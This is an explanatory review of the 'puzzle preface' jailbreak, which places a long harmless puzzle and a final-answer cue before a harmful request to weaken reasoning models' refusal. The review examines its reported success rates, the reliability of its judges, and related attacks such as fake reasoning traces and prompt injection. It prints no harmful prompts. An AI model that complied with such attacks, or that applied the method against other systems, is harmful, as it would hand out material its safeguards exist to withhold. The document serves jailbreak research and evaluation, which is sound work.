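# Weakening an AI model's refusal by placing long benign puzzles before a harmful request

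## How reasoning models refuse, and how refusal is tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline some requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) described a jailbreak aimed at reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The attacker places a harmless puzzle that takes a lot of reasoning before the harmful request, and models that would refuse the request on its own often comply. The finding surprised people because they expected reasoning to make refusal more reliable, since a model that works through a request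 step by step has more chances to detect that it is harmful. Zhao and colleagues reported that very long reasoning could make refusal less reliable.

### Tokens, traces and effort settings

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The pick normally involves some chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. A model can therefore refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, which can affect refusal counts.

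A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. It generates the trace token by token, as it does the answer, and each token becomes input for the tokens that follow. The request, trace and answer form one sequence, so a long trace can put the request far from the start of the answer. In one analysis, Zhao and colleagues used traces of up to 47,000 tokens.

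Some developers also offer a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low and high. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation, as Zhao and colleagues quote it, this setting controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it responds. They add that the documentation does not specify how much the setting affects the length of the visible trace. Raising the effort setting is therefore a different experiment from lengthening the trace.

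### How models learn to refuse

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model does not reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers then train it to refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) lists the common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A further variant replaces the human raters with an AI model. If the preferred answer to a harmful request is always a refusal, then after enough examples the model refuses harmful requests, including ones that were not in the training set.

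Developers often also add separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. An outsider testing a commercial product sees only the combined result of the model and its filters.

Safety training changes what a model tends to do, but the model can still write much of what it could before. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, without a jailbreak. In their main benchmark, the success rate for these plain requests was 0%. When they drew 100 responses to each request, half of the requests produced at least one response that their stricter judge counted as harmful. They describe the training as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, so one half is a rough figure.

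### Inside the network

Explanations of the puzzle attack rest on measurements inside the model, and these need a little vocabulary.

Each token enters the network as a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3-14B, the open model on which Zhao and colleagues did most of their internal measurements, has 40 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at a particular layer and token is called an activation. The model predicts the next token from the activation at the last token. Researchers find the refusal direction by comparing activations across many requests and looking for a pattern that goes with refusal.

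Most of a layer's work concerns one token at a time. The exception is attention, which moves information between tokens. For the token in hand, an attention head gives a score to that token and to every token before it, and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token t = exp(score of t) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all those tokens

The head then passes on a weighted average of the information at those tokens. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and each scores tokens in its own way. One may put nearly all its weight on the preceding token, while another spreads its weight over a whole paragraph.

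An attention head's weights always sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose a harmful request is 20 tokens long and a head scores every token equally. The request gets 2% of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 20,000. But real heads score tokens unequally. If the head scores the request's tokens ten points above the rest, the request still gets about 96% of the weight at 20,000 tokens. A long puzzle can therefore take weight away from a request, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that it will, so the effect has to be measured.

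In a reasoning model, the trace seems to take part in refusal too. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They altered its activations to push it towards compliance. When they left the original trace in place, the push reversed at most 39% of refusals with one version of the refusal direction and 43% with another. When they deleted the trace, the first version reversed 70%. When they let the model write a new trace under the same push, it reversed 94%. When they inserted the new traces without the push, the model still complied with 48% of the requests.

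So the original trace was helping to sustain the refusal, and a different trace could by itself undo about half of the refusals. This result comes from one model with eight billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues did not establish which steps in a trace are responsible. Still, it makes it reasonable to examine the trace's content to explain a weakened refusal when a puzzle has filled the trace.

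### Counting jailbreaks

To test a jailbreak, researchers need a set of harmful requests and a judge, the model or rule that decides whether a response counts as harmful compliance. The attack success rate is the share of requests on which the model complied, according to the judge. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P, for a given harmful goal G, such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True. Because the judge is part of this definition, changing the judge changes the task.

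Research in this area often uses two public collections of requests. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, in seven subject categories that include cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. Mazeika and colleagues chose behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public model to carry out, and tried to exclude requests with an innocent use. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Roughly a quarter of these requests come from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. JailbreakBench also pairs each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic. This helps detect models that refuse everything, which would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the benign requests.

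Collections like these become outdated. *JailbreakBench* dates from 2024, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) raises the possibility that some of its requests no longer violate developers' updated policies. Answering such a request is not necessarily a failure.

The choice of judge causes more trouble. In an invented example, a user uses a jailbreak to ask for a letter that falsely accuses a colleague of theft. The model replies that the letter should be firm, well organised and include dates, but does not write it. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology, finds none and records the jailbreak as a success.

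Another judge follows the rubric from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It records whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise the two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged, so the score is (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8. If the reply earns a 2 on each scale, it scores 0.25, and with a cut-off of 0.5 this judge records a failed attack, so the same reply counts as a success in one study but not in the other.

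Different scoring methods can give very different success rates for the same jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues tested one that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% when judged by phrase matching and 2.7% when judged by a model applying the StrongREJECT rubric. They found that 31 of the 50 final responses selected for one model only translated the request back into English. Judges can also disagree about which model is more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, it succeeded on 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

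Phrase matching is plainly a poor judge, and newer studies mostly use a language model. Which one to trust is less clear. Three papers compared judges with human labels and got three different pictures (*CASCADE* reports two settings):

| Judge | Mazeika and colleagues | Chao and colleagues | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 69.9% | 56.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.4% and 84.7% |
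| HarmBench's own judge | 93.2% | 78.3% | 82.0% and 90.0% |

The sets of responses and the instructions given to GPT-4 both differ. Chao and colleagues included 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and HarmBench's judge wrongly flagged many of them. The team chose Llama-3-70B as its judge, an open model that agreed with their human experts 90.7% of the time.

A judge with good average accuracy can still perform badly on the responses that jailbreaks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human-verified labels on responses to HarmBench requests and found that the judges it tested did only slightly better than chance. They would do better in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that an automated judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out all the easy refusals. But those marked responses are the ones counted as successes in an attack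 success rate. The paper also found that attacks that sample many responses gain the most from judges' mistakes, since each extra response is another chance for a judge to mark a harmless response as harmful.

Extra attempts raise the success rate even when the judge is perfect. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, that chance is about 60% after ninety attempts. Two success rates are comparable only if the attacks had similar numbers of tries. The attack that Zhao and colleagues tested can revise its prompt and try again, so its success rates are not the chance that a single message succeeds.

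Judges also differ in what they measure. Under HarmBench's criteria, a clear attempt at the harmful task counts as a successful attack even if the code it contains would not run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safety from its skill. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how much help an attacker gets, and they found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make a model less capable. The HarmBench standard is better for testing whether long reasoning weakens refusal, because a clumsy attempt is still a failure to refuse, but it overestimates danger.

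With reasoning models, testers must also decide whether the judge should see the trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the judge saw only the prompt and the final response, so a model that spelled out harmful material in its trace and then declined in its answer would pass. Matching stock refusal phrases is also less reliable with these models. On 50 hand-labelled responses, Yang and colleagues found that phrase matching caught only 36% of the refusals, while a dedicated safety model caught 84%.

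For their main results, Zhao and colleagues used 100 requests from HarmBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model that was also one of the models attacked, judged the responses by the JailbreakBench standard. The 90.7% agreement that Chao and colleagues measured was for Llama-3-70B, so it does not carry over to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges may under- or overestimate refusal.

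## The puzzle-preface attack and its reported success rates

In Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, an attack named by Zhao and colleagues, the prompt begins with a harmless puzzle (the puzzle preface) and ends with the harmful request and a short cue that the final answer is due. The model works through the puzzle in its reasoning trace, often for more than five minutes, before it answers the request. This is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker uses only the access any customer has and doesn't touch the model's internals.

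### Who writes the long text

The model writes most of the text in this attack. A one-page puzzle can lead it to produce a reasoning trace many times longer, and the attacker does not choose its wording.

In the puzzle attack, the model produces the long text itself, but in other studies of long inputs the user supplies it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) takes requests from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests, and places them in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. Some requests appear word for word, and others appear as fragments that the model has to piece together.

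In a third kind of attack, the attacker imitates the model's reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the attacker writes a fake reasoning trace that argues for compliance and puts it in the prompt, and the model treats it as its own. In the puzzle attack, the model writes the trace itself, and most of it concerns the puzzle.

Because the model writes the trace itself, a filter that reads only the user's message gets a puzzle of ordinary length followed by a request. Researchers also have less control over the experiment. They cannot set the trace's length directly, so they have to influence it through the prompt or edit the trace afterwards.

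Five minutes is a loose measure of reasoning length because it depends on how fast the provider's computers generate text. At 50 tokens a second, a model generates 15,000 tokens in that time, and at 150 it generates 45,000. Zhao and colleagues also report that they standardised the maximum generation length at 8,000 tokens "where applicable". A model generating only 27 tokens a second would reach that limit in five minutes. The cap cannot have applied to the 47,000-token trace in their internal analysis, and it probably did not cover the commercial models' traces, though the wording is unclear on this.

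### Design and headline results

Zhao and colleagues sent their 100 HarmBench requests to four commercial reasoning models. A separate language model wrote the attack prompts and revised them using feedback from the target. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge and one of the four targets, as an example of a model that can do this. For comparison, they ran three earlier attacks on reasoning models (Mousetrap, H-CoT and AutoRAN) against the same targets.

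| Target | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 99% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 94% | 87.5% to 97.2% |
| Grok 3 Mini | xAI | 100% | 96.3% to 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | 94% | 87.5% to 97.2% |
| All four, under the three earlier attacks | | 5% to 69% | |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. For a success share p among n requests, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

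(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

They account for chance in the choice of the 100 requests, assuming these resemble a random sample of similar requests, but not for mistakes by the judge or the number of attempts behind each success.

If the best earlier result, 69%, also came from 100 requests, its confidence interval runs from 59% to 77%. That range is well below every interval for the puzzle attack, so the choice of requests does not explain the gap. The differences between the four targets are much smaller. Gemini's interval overlaps Claude's, for instance, and the results give little reason to call one safer than the other.

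The paper also reports a 100% success rate on four reasoning models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. These results show that the attack also works on models from outside the United States, but they may be weaker evidence that the puzzle is especially effective. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that H-CoT, one of the three earlier attacks, succeeded on 92% of its requests against both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, a relative of Qwen3-Max. When an older attack already does that well, even a perfect score can show only a small advantage.

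Early press coverage mixed these results with figures from another experiment. In the Fortune article *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, Nolan (2025) wrote that success rates rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% or more with extended reasoning, and that the weakness affected nearly every major model on the market. Nolan did not mention that the rising figures came from a pilot on one open model. The commercial results in the table are success rates for the complete attack and do not show how the rate changes with reasoning length.

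### What the models do with a plain request

The results table in the paper has no column for the same 100 requests sent without a puzzle, which would be the most useful comparison. A success rate of 94% would be a gain of 64 percentage points if the model already complied with 30% of the requests without a puzzle, but a gain of 94 points if it complied with none.

Two other studies give a rough idea of how often two of the four models comply with plain harmful requests. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* sent models the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT collection, and each model tested, including o4-mini, complied with 0% to 4% of them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested Claude 4 Sonnet (officially Claude Sonnet 4), which complied with about 3% of plain requests on a single try, and 5% or 6% when a success on any of the allowed tries counted.

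Neither study used the same requests and judge as Zhao and colleagues, so subtracting one number from the other only approximates the gain. Still, the gap between 6% and 94% is far larger than these differences are likely to produce. The attack must account for most of the increase on o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini is less certain.

The figures in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* also help show whether persistence alone could produce a high success rate. For some models it nearly does. Vicuna, an early open chat model, complied with about 30% of plain requests on one try and with between 58% and 94% over the full number of tries allowed. GPT-3.5 went from about 31% to between 46% and 63%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate barely rose with extra tries. Two independent tries with a 3% chance each would already give about 6%, so the model must have refused mostly the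 same requests every time. An attacker who only repeated the plain request to Claude 4 Sonnet would fall far short of 94%.

The situation is different for an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal, because each try uses a new prompt. The comparison with the earlier attacks depends on how many of these tries each method had.

### Were the earlier attacks given a fair trial?

The three earlier attacks also exploit the reasoning process. Mousetrap sends the request through a chain of chaotic transformations that the model has to undo. H-CoT manipulates the intermediate steps in which a model normally assesses whether a request is safe. AutoRAN uses a weaker model to simulate the target's reasoning, then revises its prompts based on the reasoning the target displays.

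H-CoT, Mousetrap and AutoRAN all had much higher success rates in earlier reports than in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, where none of them exceeded 69% on any target. According to *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), H-CoT had achieved over 90% and Mousetrap over 80% across several reasoning models. In *Unreal Thinking* (2026), Chang, Zhu and colleagues describe AutoRAN's success rates as near-perfect after a few interactions.

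Differences between the models tested could explain some of the drop. The H-CoT team attacked older models, such as o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which may have been easier targets, and developers may have trained newer models against published attacks. A change of model does not explain AutoRAN's lower rate on o4-mini, though, because AutoRAN's original tests included that model. *TRAP* (2026), which compares several jailbreaks under one evaluator, treats the original papers' results as separate evaluation conditions because they differ in model version, provider, judge and settings. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* reran H-CoT with one judge and one set of requests, and the success rate still varied widely by model, with 36% against GPT-5, 54% against o1-mini, 86% against o3-mini and 90% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

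That last figure complicates the comparison, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a smaller model in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which no earlier attack exceeded 69% in the table by Zhao and colleagues. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models, requests and judges all differ, but they suggest that a rerun by a different team could produce a much higher baseline.

Unequal numbers of attempts could matter as much. An attack with a 40% chance of success per try scores 40% with one try per request and 92% with five independent tries, so a table could show a large improvement where none existed. Zhao and colleagues' comparison lists one success rate for each attack and target, with no number of attempts beside it. They describe their evaluation criteria as consistent, but consistent judging does not by itself establish that every method had the same number of queries.

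Unequal numbers of attempts are a less convincing explanation for the gap between the puzzle attack and the lowest earlier success rates. An attack with a 5% chance per try would need about 55 independent tries to reach a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. So the puzzle attack very probably beats the weakest of the earlier results. The size of its lead over the strongest ones is uncertain. A fair test would give each method the same number of queries to the target, the same kind of feedback and the same stopping rule.

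### One model as judge, target and possible attacker

Gemini 2.5 Pro was both judge and target, which looks like a conflict of interest, though the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A model may be less likely to flag text that resembles its own, which would lower Gemini's measured success rate. A judge may also miss harmful content that follows a long puzzle solution, which would lower all four rates. But a judge may instead flag a vague or useless reply because the request was harmful, which would raise measured success.

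Gemini's 99% attack success rate shows no obvious sign of special treatment, since it lies between the 94% for o4-mini and Claude and the 100% for Grok. If Gemini also wrote the attack prompts, they evidently worked on other companies' models too. But the same judge scored all four models, so comparing their rates would not reveal an error that affected them all equally.

How large would such an error have to be? Let p be the true share of requests on which the model complied. Suppose the judge catches every real success and wrongly flags a fraction f of the failures. The reported rate is then:

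p + f(1 − p)

If each request had only one response, no ordinary amount of judging error could explain the reported 94% success rate. The judge would have to count about 81% of failures as successes for the true rate to be 69%, and 88% of them for it to be 50%. Even if the judge counted half of all failures as successes, the true rate would still be 88%, which leaves most of the finding intact.

Repeated attempts weaken this reassurance. If the search continues until the judge flags a response as a success, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of failures, the reported success rate after 20 independent attempts on a model that never complied would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This example exaggerates the effect because real errors are not independent. A judge that rejects one vague answer will probably reject a similar one.

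The headline success rates rest on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments alone, so a second judge would help. Zhao and colleagues used two others, phrase matching and the language model DeepSeek-v3.1, in their experiments on the models' internals.

### The 2025 preprint and the 2026 revision

Zhao and colleagues posted the first version on 30 October 2025 and a second on 11 November. The paper was then a preprint under review, according to a page kept by one of its authors. A revision followed in May 2026. The 2025 and revised abstracts give the same success rates for the four commercial models, so the revision is not a second measurement of them.

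The abstracts differ more in how they explain the attack. The 2025 abstract by Zhao and colleagues says that middle layers encode the strength of a safety check and late layers encode its outcome. It also claims that ablation confirmed the role of certain attention heads in a "safety subnetwork". The revised abstract more cautiously describes a low-dimensional safety signal that weakens as the reasoning trace grows, and it omits the earlier claim that the attack far exceeded previous methods.

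The 2025 abstract concluded that explicit reasoning can become a means of jailbreaking "when combined with final-answer cues". The revised abstract does not mention the cue, so a reader who saw only that version might credit the whole effect to long reasoning. The headline success rates are for the complete attack, which combines the puzzle, the cue and revised prompts. To separate their contributions, researchers would have to test the cue without the puzzle and the puzzle without the cue, with the request worded the same way each time. Wording matters because at least one published example fits the request into the puzzle's story, so disguising the request may account for some of the attack's success.

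The 2025 version also has a faulty bibliography, which lists HarmBench, Mousetrap and AutoRAN twice each, under different authors and titles. The duplicates don't affect the measured rates, but they make it harder to tell exactly which versions of the earlier attacks the team ran.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text-based models on a subset of HarmBench and relied on automated judges. They also studied refusal mainly through activation directions and attention, and they accept that other mechanisms may contribute. Because they tested only text-based models, the success rates do not cover models that act through tools, where a harmful outcome depends on a series of actions as well as a written answer.

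The team's promise to release prompts, outputs and judge decisions matters more than usual here because developers change commercial models and eventually withdraw them, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the attack on the same systems. With the saved outputs, they could still label a sample by hand and estimate the judge's error rate without querying a model again.

### Replications and newer models

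No independent team is known to have repeated the experiment on the four commercial models. The nearest thing to a replication is a baseline in a paper about something else. Chang and colleagues were studying backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model, and they included the puzzle attack among the methods they compared with their own. They ran it on three small open models, with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge:

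| Model | AdvBench: without attack | AdvBench: with attack | StrongREJECT: without attack | StrongREJECT: with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 4% | 33% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 32% | 7% | 24% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 1% | 11% | 1% | 9% |

The attack raised compliance on every model and both collections, but the rates were far below 94%. This is weak evidence against the original figures, because the targets were ordinary chat models with three to seven billion parameters, and none was trained to write the long reasoning traces that the attack depends on. If the attack works because long reasoning weakens refusal, it should work less well on these models. Chang and colleagues also describe the baseline only briefly and do not say how many attempts it was allowed, so their version may have been weaker than the original.

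Evidence on newer commercial models comes from other attacks. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in conversations where an attacking model could retry over several turns, with three models as judges. The attacks succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude and one of five with each of the others. The 95% interval for Claude's rate runs from 12% to 77%, which is too wide to compare the models. Gemini's result is also hard to interpret because the attacking model refused three times to write an attack, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than planned.

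These results show that models from early 2026 could still be jailbroken, but they are weak evidence about the puzzle attack, because a model's resistance to one method is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. For example, none of the methods tested in *TRAP* succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but the fake reasoning trace in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* succeeded on more than 80% of requests against the same model family.

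Beyond their main targets, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini at different effort settings and included one example of a successful attack on GPT-5, which is not enough to give a success rate. They also told the developers about the attack before publication, so a failed attempt on a newer model could reflect a specific fix as easily as a general improvement in refusal. All four commercial models in the main experiment have since been superseded, and it is unknown whether the attack would work as well on their successors.

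## Does longer reasoning weaken refusal?

The puzzle attack changes several things at once, so researchers must vary only the amount of reasoning to test whether long reasoning itself weakens refusal. Zhao and colleagues ran two small experiments in this direction. Other teams had already studied whether extra reasoning makes models safer, and many of their results suggest that it does.

### Puzzle length, trace length and effort

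"Longer reasoning" can mean a longer puzzle from the attacker, a longer reasoning trace from the model, or a higher effort setting.

A puzzle's length and the model's effort setting are often poor guides to how much the model will reason. A one-line chess problem may take thousands of tokens to solve, while a page-long word problem may need only one subtraction. A model can also write more about a hard puzzle on low effort than about an easy question on high effort.

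Refusal dilution is a hypothesis about the number of harmless tokens in the reasoning trace. An experiment that varies only the effort setting tests this hypothesis if the researchers also count the tokens the model wrote. Comparing traces that happened to be long with traces that happened to be short is not enough, because odd or difficult prompts tend to produce long traces and may also be harder to refuse for unrelated reasons.

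### The s1-32B pilot and the GPT-5-mini test

In their pilot, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 HarmBench requests, without any puzzle, to s1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. In one condition, they replaced the model's reasoning with a short placeholder stating that it had finished thinking. In another, the model reasoned normally, and in the last, they added an instruction to work through the problem step by step. They used GPT-4o mini to judge the responses.

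The GPT-5-mini test ran the full attack, including the puzzle, on 50 randomly chosen HarmBench requests at three reasoning-effort settings. The confidence intervals below were calculated with Wilson's formula.

| Model | Condition | Complied | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B, no puzzle | Placeholder instead of reasoning | 27 of 100 | 27% | 19% to 36% |
| s1-32B, no puzzle | Natural length | 51 of 100 | 51% | 41% to 61% |
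| s1-32B, no puzzle | Prompted to reason longer | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| GPT-5-mini, full attack | Minimal effort | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58% to 83% |
| GPT-5-mini, full attack | Low effort | 38 of 50 | 76% | 63% to 86% |
| GPT-5-mini, full attack | High effort | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54% to 79% |

The three intervals for s1-32B do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise. Trace length is only one possible cause. The instruction to work step by step lengthens the trace, but it also frames the request as a problem to solve. A useful control would be an equally long instruction to think carefully about whether to answer. If both instructions lengthened the trace but only one raised compliance, the cause would be the content of the reasoning.

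The pilot also tests something different from refusal dilution. Its prompts contained no puzzle, so the model was presumably reasoning about the harmful request itself, and the trace would have kept returning to the request instead of crowding it out. s1-32B also complied with about half of the plain requests at its natural reasoning length, whereas o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet complied with only a few per cent in the studies described earlier. A model that refuses so unreliably may be unusually easy to push toward either compliance or refusal.

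The GPT-5-mini results don't establish a trend, because the highest and lowest rates differ by only four requests. Assuming independent samples, the 8-point gap between low and high effort has a 95% interval of −10 to 26 points. The 2025 version of the paper nevertheless cited these figures as a sign that longer reasoning sometimes reduces robustness.

The overall success rate is more informative than the differences. Even at minimal effort, the attack succeeded on 36 of 50 requests. If the attack depends on long reasoning, a setting meant to keep reasoning short should have made it less effective. The puzzle may have led the model to reason at length despite the setting, or the attack may not need long reasoning. Token counts for the 150 runs would help show which explanation is right.

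### Evidence that more reasoning helps

In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about explicit safety rules before it answers. They hoped that a model that could recall and apply a rule would handle requests unlike any in its training. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as an example of the view they are challenging. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues are concerned with reasoning about a puzzle, not about safety rules.

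A month later, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, tested whether extra reasoning protects a model not specially trained against the attacks it faces. Their paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, refers to the computation a model uses while responding. In a reasoning model, most of the extra computation goes into a longer reasoning trace. The team varied how much reasoning they requested from o1-preview and o1-mini and measured how often attacks succeeded.

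Many of their tests used artificial tasks with a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker filled with material meant to make it give a wrong number. As reasoning increased, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero. In some tests it rose at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

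Their test on StrongREJECT is closer to the question of refusal. They combined 60 harmful requests with 35 published jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the lowest tenth of the safety scores, so a model could not score well by resisting only the weak jailbreaks. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview at five compute levels without knowing which level they faced. The testers collected 20 prompts that worked at each level, and the researchers then tried each set on the other four levels.

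| Requested compute level | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Each transfer figure is the share of 80 prompts that succeeded against the level in that row. The lowest level was clearly the weakest on both measures. The benefits of further steps were uneven, and the averages in the last column are based on only 20 successes per level.

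In one test, extra reasoning did little to protect the target model from an attacker that could keep adapting its wording. The attacker, a language model, had up to 25 attempts to rewrite each harmful request, with feedback on its failures, and usually succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. They say the rewrites often removed the harmful intent, so a helpful answer no longer broke the target's policy, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and counted a success. Their published example fits this explanation. Their evidence for robustness is therefore weakest where an attacker can keep adapting the wording, as in the puzzle attack.

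### Unusually long traces

In the same paper, Zaremba and colleagues reported an early sign of the problem that Zhao and colleagues later described. They compared runs at the same requested compute level by how much reasoning the model actually used. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in runs near the median. The researchers called this "nerd sniping" and attributed it to models getting stuck in unproductive loops.

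They warned that an attacker could cause this deliberately by getting a model to spend its reasoning on something unrelated to its safety policy. Their automated attacker had already found such distractions in some cases, and the model sometimes used an abnormally large amount of compute. They gave this warning in January 2025, nine months before the first version of Zhao and colleagues' paper.

More reasoning helped on average, even though the longest traces did worse. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that attacks succeed in 20% of ordinary runs and 30% of unusually long ones at low effort, and in 5% and 15% at high effort. Raising the effort makes attacks less successful in both kinds of run, but at each setting they still succeed more often in the long runs.

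However, the comparison within a setting is only a correlation. A confusing prompt could both lengthen the trace and make the attack succeed, even if the length itself did not contribute. The result therefore makes a distraction attack plausible but does not establish that extra tokens weaken refusal.

### Tests on open models

Researchers have more control over open models because they can interrupt or extend the trace directly. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 12 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using budget forcing, a technique from the team that built s1-32B. The software ends the trace at a chosen limit and asks for the final answer, or adds a cue to continue if the model tries to stop early. Because the request stays the same, this test isolates the effect of length better than the s1-32B pilot did, although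 the cue to continue may encourage the model to reconsider.

Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens helped models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is supposed to process. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of the planted instructions at the shortest limit and about 75% at the longest. But raising the limit barely changed how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every limit.

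Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning helped in the injection test because the prompt told the model to ignore other instructions, and more reasoning gave it more chance to notice and apply that clear rule. Harmful requests are more ambiguous, and the prompt for those contained no such rule. They note that OpenAI's results also showed little benefit for harmful requests, although this is truer of the rewriting test than of the StrongREJECT test.

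The refusal rate stayed flat between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning always helps and equally against the idea that length alone weakens refusal. The experiment did not include a puzzle, so it doesn't show whether 16,000 tokens of unrelated reasoning would have a different effect.

The result also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning trace or the final answer. When Wu and colleagues judged the trace, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the limit rose. Their explanation is that each extra token, like each repeated attempt, is another chance for harmful material to appear. If users can see the trace, a longer one can therefore expose them to more harmful content even when the model is no more likely to comply in its final answer.

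*SafeChain* (2025) found another pattern in DeepSeek's R1 models, which were safer than with their default reasoning whether the trace was lengthened, shortened or removed. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes the two methods used to shorten or remove the trace. One inserts an empty trace, which worked best of the three methods. The other starts the trace with a brief remark that the model can answer without much thought, much like the placeholder in the s1-32B pilot.

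Removing the trace helped, which agrees with the pilot, but so did lengthening it, which contradicts the pilot. *SafeChain* hypothesizes that a longer trace lets the model reflect on its reasoning so far. Whether a model does so presumably depends on how the researchers get it to continue. A cue to keep thinking may lead it to reconsider, while an instruction to solve the problem step by step may not.

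Differences between models probably matter too. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute improves robustness more when the model is already robust, and when the parts of an attack resemble its training data. This could explain why OpenAI's models gained from reasoning and s1-32B did not, though it does not by itself explain why s1-32B got worse.

In the 2026 study *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, higher reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-120B safer at every context length, with diminishing returns. The model had to piece together a harmful request from scattered fragments, and the paper suggests that this work may leave less of a limited reasoning budget for recognising the harm. A puzzle could have the same effect, though the study did not test one.

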